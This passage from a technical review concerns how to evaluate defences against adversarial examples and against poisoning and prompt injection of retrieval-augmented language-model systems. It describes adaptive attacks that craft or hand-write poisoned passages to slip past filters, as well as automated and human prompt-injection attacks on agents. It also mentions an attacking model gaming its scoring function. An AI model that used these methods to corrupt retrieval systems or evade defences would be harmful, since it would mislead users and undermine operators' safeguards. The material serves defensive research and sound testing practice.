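The test missed the faults in two evaluations. For EMPIR, the attack worked, but the developers had aimed it away from the label the classifier predicted instead of away from the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. For the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

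All thirteen original evaluations were faulty, so the result of eleven out of thirteen measures how often the test catches a weak attack, not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95%. Some of those attacks could probably be made stronger, but finding a planted example can be harder than attacking the original defence.

Standard software now includes some similar checks. Pintor and colleagues report that AutoAttack warns the user about randomness and zero gradients, and that RobustBench flags a result if a black-box attack beats the gradient attacks. Some faults still go undetected. For example, two years after the planted test appeared, *DiffBreak* reported incorrect gradients in tests of purification defences.

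### Checks that retrieval studies already use

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses several checks that help show which step of its defence stopped a poisoning attack. The defence, also called GuardRAG, retrieves ten passages instead of five, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group if that group has at least three passages.

The first check is to run the attack without the defence. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, GuardRAG reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77% to 6% with Llama 2 13B, and from 30% to 8% with GPT-4o. The similar rates under GuardRAG don't show that it was equally effective with both models, because most of the attacks on GPT-4o failed even without it.

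The second check is to record how many poisoned passages the retriever fetches. Jiao and colleagues built an adaptive attack that generates 15 candidate passages and uses feedback from the defence to choose five. At least three of the five reached the top ten for 93% of questions, so poor retrieval explains few of the failures. GuardRAG removed 72% of the poisoned passages retrieved, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 77% to 23%. A further test could generate 30 candidates and see whether the ASR rises, which would be equivalent to doubling the number of steps in an image attack.

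The share of poison that the defence removes can also show that an attack was weak. Jiao and colleagues tried another adaptation, meant to split five poisoned passages into groups of three and two, and GuardRAG reduced its ASR from 76% to 6%. But GuardRAG removes only one group per question, so if it had treated the passages as two groups, it could have removed at most three of the five, or 60%. It removed 99% of the retrieved poison, so it probably put all five in the same group. The 6% is therefore weak evidence of how GuardRAG would handle passages that form separate groups.

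The third check is to switch off one component of the defence at a time. With three poisoned passages and Llama, the attack success rate on HotpotQA was 76% with no defence. It was 74% with ten retrieved passages but no filtering, 8% with filtering but only five passages, and 3% with both. The filter accounts for nearly all of the reduction, so an adaptive attack should concentrate on it. TrustRAG makes a similar comparison by testing its filter without its second stage.

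As with images, comparing budgets and levels of access can show that an attack is weak. With GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, the ASR under GuardRAG was 12% with three poisoned passages but 2% with five. An attacker who may insert five can choose to insert three, so the achievable ASR with a budget of five is at least 12%, apart from sampling error. Similarly, PoisonedRAG had a lower ASR against RAGuard on NQ in its white-box version than in its black-box version. This reflects a weak white-box attack, because a white-box attacker could use the black-box passages.

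### Two further checks, by analogy with images

The next two checks are proposals based on the image tests, not procedures taken from a retrieval study.

Retrieval studies often vary the poison budget B, and a tester could also use B to check the attack. They would work out from the defence's design the value of B at which it should fail, then test whether the attack succeeds at that value. A voting defence such as RobustRAG should fail once poisoned passages outnumber the clean ones that answer the question. If raising B to that point does not raise the ASR, the attack probably has a fault.

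For GuardRAG, the tester should lower B instead. Its filter cannot remove two poisoned passages unless it groups them with a clean one. Jiao and colleagues tested it with three and five, and acknowledge that the defence may be unreliable when the retriever fetches only a few poisoned passages. If the ASR stayed low with two, something other than the filter would probably be stopping the attack.

No value of B guarantees success the way an unlimited perturbation does. Even when every retrieved passage is poisoned, a defence can discard them all and let the model answer from memory, as TrustRAG often does. A tester who finds a low ASR at that point should check what the model received.

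The other check is a retrieval version of planting an adversarial example. The tester takes a question on which the automated attack failed and writes a poisoned passage for it by hand. Then they check whether the retriever fetches the passage, the filter keeps it and the model gives the target answer. If all three happen and the passage obeys the threat model, the automated attack missed a passage that works, and the question counts as a success for the attacker.

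If nobody can write such a passage, the tester can loosen the filter's cut-off just enough to let a known passage through, then rerun the automated attack. The attack should find a passage that works, though not necessarily the same one. The tester should also run a stored set of passages on the loosened system, for the same reason that Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search. If those passages succeed too, the test is too easy. If the filter compares passages with one another, the tester needs to plant a full set, because a passage that survives alone may not survive alongside similar ones.

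### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above chance when ε = 0.5 | Masked gradients or a bug in the attack | Look for zero or unstable gradients, and try a black-box attack |
| ASR falls as ε or B grows | The attack uses the larger budget badly | Keep the best result from smaller budgets and retune the attack |
| ASR still rises with more steps or candidates | The search stopped too early | Keep doubling until the ASR levels off |
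| Black-box or random search beats the gradient attack | Misleading gradients, or a classifier that errs by chance | Compare image by image, and resubmit unaltered images |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack misses planted examples | A weak attack, or too hard a test | Make the test easier and compare with random search |
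| Poisoning often fails without a defence | The passages do not persuade this model | Rewrite them for this model before testing the defence |
| Few poisoned passages reach the top K | The passages match the question poorly | Improve retrieval, or insert them directly to test the later steps |
| The filter removes most of the poison | The passages still show the sign it detects | Vary that sign, measuring it as the filter does |
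| Poison survives but the answer is correct | Clean passages or the model's memory outweigh it | Change the number of passages or the argument, and inspect what the model received |

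## Standard attack suites, automated attackers and human testers

Many tests are weak because the tester got a routine choice wrong, such as the step size or the loss. The developers of a standard suite make these choices in advance, so that anyone can run the same competent test. But they cannot tailor the suite to a defence that does not exist yet. Researchers disagree about how much of this tailoring a program can do.

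### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated robustness results on the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). Most papers had also tested only with PGD or weaker versions of it. Croce and Hein's package, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks.

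| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | The same, aiming at one wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of nine wrong labels |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine wrong labels |
| Square Attack | Uses the classifier's outputs but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

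Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The search therefore starts broad and becomes finer, and a longer run spends more steps on the broad part.

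The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss fixes a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog scores of 10 for dog, 6 for cat and 2 for truck. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of "dog" rises from 98% to a value that the computer rounds to 100%, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The DLR loss divides the lead of the correct label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

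DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i other than y.

In the example this is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 after the multiplication. It becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest score.

Croce and Hein compared these changes on 43 defended classifiers. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%, so changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than automating the step size did.

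Users don't need to tune AutoAttack for each defence. Croce and Hein chose its constants, such as the three-quarters threshold, once and did not change them. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

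### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of models based on AutoAttack. The organisers run AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves, under the same limits. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders and received too few to stay up to date.

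RobustBench does not accept three kinds of classifier:

- Those whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round pixel values. An attacker needs a stand-in such as BPDA, and no standard stand-in suits every defence.
- Those that make random choices. Averaging over the choices often helps the attacker but is not always enough, and the label for one image can change between runs.
- Those that run an optimisation while classifying an image, because computing gradients through it is very difficult or expensive.

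Croce and colleagues argue that unproven defences of these kinds often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that their rules may bias the ranking and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. ME-Net and diffusion-based purification defences could not enter under these rules, because both make random choices. The ranking is therefore mostly useful for comparing ordinary deterministic networks, many of them adversarially trained.

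RobustBench flags a model it has accepted when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable. The organisers then run adaptive attacks and invite others to do so. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. In an early version of the CIFAR-10 ranking, this figure was within 0.06 percentage points of AutoAttack's for each of the top three models. That is encouraging, but the additional attack in those three cases was also general-purpose rather than built for the model.

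### How a standard suite becomes a fixed attack

Developers who know the test can fit their defences to it without meaning to. A team that tries twenty variants of a defence and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score has selected for resistance to the four attacks in that suite. This risk is one reason Croce and colleagues ask for outside evaluations.

AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of the defence with dummy labels by at least 29 percentage points. As described, this defence breaks none of RobustBench's three rules, since it has gradients and seems to use neither random choices nor an optimisation loop. Even if a benchmark excludes designs that break the rules, someone still needs to read how each defence turns its scores into a label.

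Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had tried new attacks on the same two well-known defended models so often that some attacks may work better on those two than on other models.

A defence that does well on AutoAttack still needs adaptive testing because, as with other fixed tests, only a low score is conclusive.

### Whether a program can design the attack

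Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Croce and colleagues similarly say that the defences they exclude need time-consuming attacks tailored to each case.

Others have tried to automate at least part of the attack design. *CAA* (2021) combines known attacks into a sequence, though the user has to choose its length and how to weigh success against computing time. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, which removes those two choices and builds its combinations from AutoAttack's components. Such a search can find a better combination than a person would, but it can only use the attacks it is given. If none of them treats "dog" and "dummy-dog" as the same answer, a person has to notice the problem and add one that does.

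A language model that writes code is not limited to such a fixed list of parts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break image defences on their own. They started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed these to 211 diverse defences with public code, and got 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to make the code easy for students to follow.

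For each defence, the model received the code, a working version of the classifier, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images to alter. It could run programs and revise its attack any number of times. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The model worked through four steps, and the table shows for how many of the 51 real implementations it reached each step.

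| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as a single function from image to label scores | 15 | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Carry out a successful many-step attack | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. On the teaching versions it broke 13 of 24, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, or 75%. The paper gives the older model's result on real code as six defences in one place and nine in another, but either figure is a far lower success rate than on the teaching versions.

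Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. These failures reflect trouble with old code and are weak evidence of how well the models can design attacks. The later failures are more relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' claim. When a defence had misleading gradients, Claude could follow them but never worked out how to repair them, which is the part that needs a new idea for each defence.

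These results are from March 2025, and current models may do better. Carlini and colleagues noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year, so failures caused by old code were likely to become rarer. The test is cheap to repeat, as the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. But a newer model might do well because it has memorised published attacks on these defences. In 2025 this seemed to matter little, since even giving the model the attack paper did not significantly help. A fair rerun should still include defences that no published attack has broken.

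*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) is an open-source framework with more than 50 attacks. It first screens a model with a quick measure of how well the network separates the classes internally and a check for gradient masking. It then chooses attacks based on a record of what worked before. Talluri reports that the masking check was right for 92% of the configurations it flagged, and that the quick measure ranked models much as AutoAttack did (a rank correlation of at least 0.81).

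Both figures come from a preprint by the framework's only developer. The 92% does not measure how many masked models the check missed. The ranking correlation of 0.81 means that about nine in ten pairs of models are in the same order, but a screen whose rankings match AutoAttack's will also overrate a defence that AutoAttack overrates. The framework can save testers time, but these results do not show that it can adapt to a new design.

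Attacks on text provide better evidence that a program can adapt. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search full details of MELON, the language model that proposed new attack text quickly found a way to make the text act differently in MELON's two runs, without a person supplying the idea. People still chose which type of attack to use on each defence and, for attacks trained by reinforcement learning, wrote a scoring function for each one. A poor scoring function can ruin the search. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything useful about the defence.

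### Human testers and automated search

An image with 3,072 pixel values has too many to choose by hand, so image researchers write programs that search for attack images. With text, a person can write the attack directly. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text for an AI agent to read, watched what the agent did and tried again.

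The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and in most cases a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one human participant succeeded.

That comparison favours the humans because it sets the pooled attempts of many people, usually a few hundred per scenario, against a single run of the search. If 200 people each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.8%. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would also help the search considerably, since its results vary from run to run.

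The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants' effort also varied between scenarios. The competition therefore shows that all of these systems could be beaten and that the search failed to beat about three in ten, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person outperforms the search.

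The human result is also impressive because participants had feedback from the system but did not know that a defence might be present, let alone how it was designed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defence, and that academics try to break their own defences by hand and publish code that makes it easy for others to try.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded against the filter PromptGuard. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that some people returned to one version with text they already knew worked. For a competition, better measures are whether anyone succeeded, how many people tried and how many attempts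 they made.

### Benchmarks with an attacker that responds

A benchmark can supply an attacker instead of a list of attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does this for 21 tasks. In one, the tested model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the model is a coding assistant that has been shown an earlier user's password and must not reveal it.

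The attacker is a language model that writes some text, sees the reply and whether the attack worked, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts each round with no memory of the previous ones, as it would if an attacker kept opening new sessions. Jain and colleagues used three models in both roles and ran 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

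| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show their maximum. Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

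The rise in the table could come from learning or from having more attempts. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues showed one group of attackers their earlier attempts and the replies, and gave another group no history, with 15 attempts each. The attackers with history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests and those without it in none, so attempts alone achieved very little here.

However, the experiment covered only three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes. A model with no record of its earlier attempts may write nearly the same text every time. The experiment did not test 15 deliberately varied attacks written in advance, which might have done better than 15 written without such a record.

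The choice of attacker made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15 of 105 contests when attacking itself, while GPT-5.4 succeeded against it in three. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that Opus was about five times as safe. Pooling all three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but it also took three times as many contests, so running the best attacker for longer would probably have produced some of that gain.

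An automated attacker's success also depends on the program around its model. In an open competition, every attacker and defender used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and participants wrote the code to prompt it and track earlier attempts. The best attacking program's average success rate was 23.3 percentage points higher than the worst's. Much of an automated attacker's strength may therefore come from the work of the person who designed it.

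Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences of attack text and replayed them. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two models. Saving the results of an adaptive attack turns them into a fixed attack, which is much less effective against a different target. A benchmark therefore stays adaptive only if its developers release the attacker as well as the attacks it found.

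### What a suite for retrieval poisoning would need

The comparisons of retrieval defences by Zhang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues work like standard suites because each tests every defence against the same attacks. But both insert finished passages, so the attacker cannot respond to the defence. *Adaptive Adversaries* has an attacker that can respond, but it skips retrieval and places the attacker's text directly in the prompt. The design proposed below combines retrieval with a responsive attacker.

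| Fix for everyone | Leave free |
|---|---|
| The document collection, the questions and the false answers | The wording and style of the passages |
| The poison budget B and the maximum passage length | How many of the B passages to use |
| The retriever and answering model of the undefended system | The defence's design, including how many passages it retrieves |
| What the attacker knows, sees and may try | Whether a person, a language model or a search writes the passages |
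| The rule for counting a success | |

The hardest decision is whether the suite should set the retrieval depth K or let it vary by defence. RAGuard normally retrieves 15 passages and GuardRAG ten, so a suite that forced both to use five would test different defences from the ones their developers proposed. But if K varies, the same B gives the attacker a different share of the context. The suite should therefore test several values of B, some below and some above the point at which the poisoned passages outnumber the useful clean ones.

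Rules like RobustBench's would exclude nearly every retrieval system, because choosing the top K passages gives no useful gradient. Some defences, such as ReliabilityRAG when it handles many passages, also sample at random. The standard attacker would therefore have to be a search that proposes passages and revises them after seeing the result.

With 800 tries for each of 100 questions, such a search takes up to 640,000 runs of the whole system to test eight defences. Testers can reduce this number by trying stored passages first and running the search only on defences that withstand them. They can then invite outsiders to submit better attacks, as RobustBench does. For each question, the suite would keep the most successful attack from any of these sources.

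The suite should also run its search with and without feedback, allowing the same number of tries each way, to show whether a success came from adapting to the defence or just from making many attempts. When a stronger language model becomes available as the attacker, the organisers should retest the old defences too. Otherwise, a defence tested earlier would keep a better score only because it had faced a weaker attacker.

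## Scoring attack success, wrong answers and lost accuracy

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the tester averages it with weaker ones, misjudges which replies count as successes, or overlooks that the defence works mainly by refusing to answer.

### The worst attack on each input

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on five inputs.

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Any attack |
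|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| 3 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ASR | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The average ASR is 33% and the best single attack reaches 40%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each input succeeds on 80%. Let s(i, a) be 1 if attack a succeeds on input i and 0 if it fails. For N inputs,

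(1/N) · Σ max s(i, a) ≥ max (1/N) · Σ s(i, a),

where both maxima are over the attacks and both sums over the inputs. The left side can't be smaller, because on every input the best available attack does at least as well as any one attack chosen for all of them.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses the term "attack bundling" for combining several attacks by choosing the most successful one for each input. The example given there shows how far the combined attack success rate (ASR) can exceed the highest ASR of any single attack. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 inputs, every attack has an ASR of 1%, but together they succeed on all 100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says the two figures are often very close in practice. The gap is large only when the attacks succeed on different inputs, which a tester can't know without recording each attack's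 outcome on each input.

The per-input figure assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and see which one works. An operator might prevent this by banning accounts that seem to be experimenting, although an attacker with their own copy of the system can experiment on that. Other attackers may not see the input in time to try more than one attack. If the defence makes random choices, the best of several tries may have succeeded by luck. Goodfellow suggests choosing the attack input that does best on average over repeated runs. The tester should then score that input on fresh runs.

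For a fair comparison, two defences must also face the same attacks and the same number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken unequal testing to a medical trial that sets one treatment's two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate, which would be unfair however many patients the trial included.

### Four answers to each question

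In retrieval systems, a defence can also change answers that the attack did not affect. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong therefore save four answers to each question, keeping the model and its settings the same. The table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA replies contained the false answer, with one poisoned passage per question and TrustRAG as the defence.

| Passages retrieved from | Without the defence | With the defence |
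|---|---|---|
| The clean collection | 17 | 29 |
| The poisoned collection | 60 | 60 |

A target answer counts as prevented if the model gives it on poisoned retrieval without the defence but not with it. It counts as introduced if the model gives it only with the defence. Let P and J be the shares of all questions with prevented and introduced target answers, and let r be the rate in each cell, with c for clean, p for poisoned, 0 for no defence and 1 for the defence. Then

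- net reduction N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1
- clean-target change H = r_c1 − r_c0
- their sum Γ = N + H = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1).

TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20, so N is zero. If only the prevented answers were reported, TrustRAG could be credited with stopping a third of the 60 successful attacks. Comparing ASR with and without the defence avoids that mistake because it gives N directly, but it doesn't show that 40 answers changed.

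The sum Γ measures how much the defence shrinks the rise in false answers that poisoning causes. Here the rise was 43 points without TrustRAG and 31 with it, so Γ is 12. All 12 points come from H, because the false answer appeared more often on clean retrieval with TrustRAG than without it, so they do not show an improvement. Dahal and Xiong therefore always report N, H and the poisoned rate beside Γ.

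### Mentioning a false answer or endorsing it

These counts come from string matching, which includes any reply that contains the false answer, even one that rejects it. Dahal and Xiong therefore read all 40 pairs of replies in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed that TrustRAG prevented the false answer in 16 of the 20 pairs where it appeared to, but that it introduced the false answer in only six of the 20 where it appeared to. In the other 14, the defended reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

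The language-model judge counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it, a net reduction of 24. The manual check found a net reduction of only 10 (16 − 6), but it left out 40 questions for which both replies mentioned the false answer. TrustRAG probably turned an endorsement into a rejection in some of those, so the two figures are compatible.

The judge was also uncertain about nine replies without TrustRAG and ten with it. If all ten replies with TrustRAG were endorsements and none of the nine without it were, TrustRAG would have reduced endorsements by 14. In the opposite case, the reduction would be 33. TrustRAG therefore helped on this test, but by an uncertain amount.

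On Natural Questions (NQ), whether KeywordAgg or the cautious prompt ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. KeywordAgg is Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword method, and the cautious prompt only tells the model to beware of unreliable evidence. Each figure is out of 100 questions with one poisoned passage.

| Defence | Mentions the false answer | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
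|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |
| Cautious prompt | 70 | 55 | 13 |

KeywordAgg looks slightly better by string matching, but TrustRAG has far fewer endorsements. Even if every uncertain reply under TrustRAG were an endorsement and none under KeywordAgg were, TrustRAG would have 18 and KeywordAgg 20. TrustRAG's replies are often long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, so there is more room for a reply to include an answer while rejecting it. The cautious prompt made results worse under both scoring rules.

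String matching can also miss successes if the test program saves only part of each reply. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's replies. On HotpotQA, it found the false answer in 23 replies when there was one poisoned passage and in 26 when there were five. Dahal and Xiong still had the raw outputs, so they could recover the full replies without running the model again, and the counts rose to 60 and 91.

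The stricter rule, which also requires the correct answer to be absent, can instead miss successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an attack that planted fake amendment notices in a collection of UK building regulations. All 18 replies gave the fake value as the replacement for the original. Because the replies still contained the original value, the strict rule counted no successes and marked ten of them as fully correct.

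### Errors by the judge

A judge that reads for meaning avoids some of these faults but makes its own mistakes. In a blind check of 100 replies, human readers agreed with 64 of the 69 definite verdicts that Dahal and Xiong's judge gave on endorsement, but with only 50 of its 68 definite verdicts on whether an answer was correct. Many of the replies were chosen because they were difficult, so agreement on ordinary replies may be higher.

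If the true ASR is p, the judge recognises a share u of real successes and wrongly counts a share v of failures, the measured ASR is

p · u + (1 − p) · v.

Suppose two defences both have a true ASR of 10%, and the judge recognises 95% of real successes. If the judge also counts 2% of failed attacks on the first defence as successes, the measured ASR is 11.3%. If the second defence writes long replies that quote the false answer in order to reject it, and the judge counts 20% of failed attacks on it as successes, the measured ASR is 27.5%. The defences are equally good, so the difference comes from the judge's errors, and testing more questions would not remove it.

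Chouldechova and colleagues stress the difference between an imprecise measurement and one that measures the wrong thing. To detect the second problem, human reviewers can check a random sample of replies from each defence. The sample should include replies that the judge counted as failed attacks, and the reviewers should not know which defence produced each reply.

### Refusals that look like protection

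A refusal contains no false answer, so most scoring rules count it as a failed attack. He's thesis tested the consequences of this on LightRAG, a retrieval system that also builds a graph of facts from its documents. One defence keeps passages out of the context unless their source is on an approved list. Another withholds an answer unless a second model can confirm it from the cited evidence. The attack targeted 72 questions, and the last column covers 78 that it did not target.

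| Defence | ASR | Refused | Correct, of all targeted questions | Correct, of those answered | Correct on untargeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 32.1% |

Using both defences reduces the ASR to zero, and accuracy on the answered questions is almost as high as with the approved list alone. But of all the targeted questions, the system refuses about three-quarters and answers only 19.4% correctly, which is fewer than with no defence. Its accuracy on untargeted questions also falls from 89.7% to 32.1%.

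This is a master's thesis on one system, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But the scoring problem would remain, because any defence can reach an ASR of zero by refusing every question. The thesis recommends reporting three measures beside every ASR: the refusal rate, accuracy with refusals counted as wrong, and the loss of accuracy on clean questions. It also recommends stating whether a defence detected false content or only excluded documents because of their source.

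Refusing can still be better than giving a dangerous value, so the results should list refusals in their own row. An operator who would accept refusals can then tell them apart from correct answers and other mistakes.

### Accuracy on clean inputs and false alarms

TrustRAG's loss of accuracy on clean passages in the 2025 benchmark shows why a low ASR is not enough. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure the same loss on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, but their judge accepted 29 of TrustRAG's replies, rejected 24 and could not decide on the other 147. Even if all 53 verdicts were right, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%, so Dahal and Xiong treat the loss as unresolved.

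The clean test needs to include inputs that the defence might wrongly reject. Every genuine document in He's main test was on the approved list, so the filter could not wrongly reject any. A later test added a genuine amendment without listing it, along with 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was unlisted and 16 when it was listed, so measured accuracy again did not fall. However, the unlisted amendment's content had still reached the model through the graph's descriptions, which the filter does not inspect and which could also carry poisoned content.

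When an image defence rejects suspicious inputs, a stricter rejection threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more ordinary images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows this trade-off at every threshold, whereas results from a single threshold can hide it.

Whether a defence is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are and how harmful the resulting mistakes are. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 88% but raises robust accuracy from 0% to 41%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when more than about 13% of inputs are adversarial. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold is about 0.15%.

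A low false-alarm rate can also mislead when attacks are rare. On HotpotQA, the retrieval-score detector caught 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was poisoned, but none of 96 when five were. It measures the gap between the passages' similarity scores, and the system refuses to answer if the gap is unusual. Dahal and Xiong set the threshold on clean questions to give about 1% false alarms. If one question in 10,000 were poisoned, a detector with that false-alarm rate and the one-passage detection rate would correctly flag about 98 questions in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000.

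The detection rate also fell on NQ, from 32 of 64 with one poisoned passage to 1 of 92 with five. A single poisoned passage probably stands out from four clean ones, whereas five poisoned passages fill the context and have similar scores. Pooling the two HotpotQA tests would give a detection rate of 38%, which would not represent either test, and an attacker allowed five passages would use all five.

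Another detector flagged contexts whose lowest similarity score was unusually low. When a context contained five poisoned passages, its lowest score was higher than that of any clean context, so reversing the rule would have separated poisoned from clean contexts perfectly. Dahal and Xiong kept the original rule because choosing the direction after seeing the attack would have tuned the detector to that attack.

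### How much 100 questions can show

Many retrieval studies use 100 questions, which leaves wide margins of error. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 4%. Five successes give an interval of about 2% to 11%, and 50 give about 40% to 60%. These are Wilson intervals, which work near 0% and 100%, where the usual formula fails.

Comparing two defences on the same questions can be more precise if the paper publishes the result for each question. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 questions against one defence and 20 against the other. If the 20 are all among the 30, the defences differ on ten questions, always in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. If instead the attack succeeds on 25 questions only against the first defence and on 15 only against the second, the overall rates are still 30% and 20%, but the p-value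 is about 0.15.

Questions may not be independent. Dahal and Xiong tested groups of ten questions that shared poisoned passages, so they resampled whole groups to calculate the margins of error for differences between systems. TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA under string matching was zero, with an interval from −12 to 13 percentage points. By that measure, TrustRAG could therefore be moderately helpful or moderately harmful.

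Models can also answer the same question differently between runs. He's thesis reports three runs of each test. Without a defence, accuracy on the poisoned questions ranged from 38.9% to 47.2%. A tester who ran each system only once could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the defence.

None of these intervals accounts for a better attack, so 0 successes in 100 attempts does not show that the worst-case ASR is below 4%.

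### What the defence could read during the test

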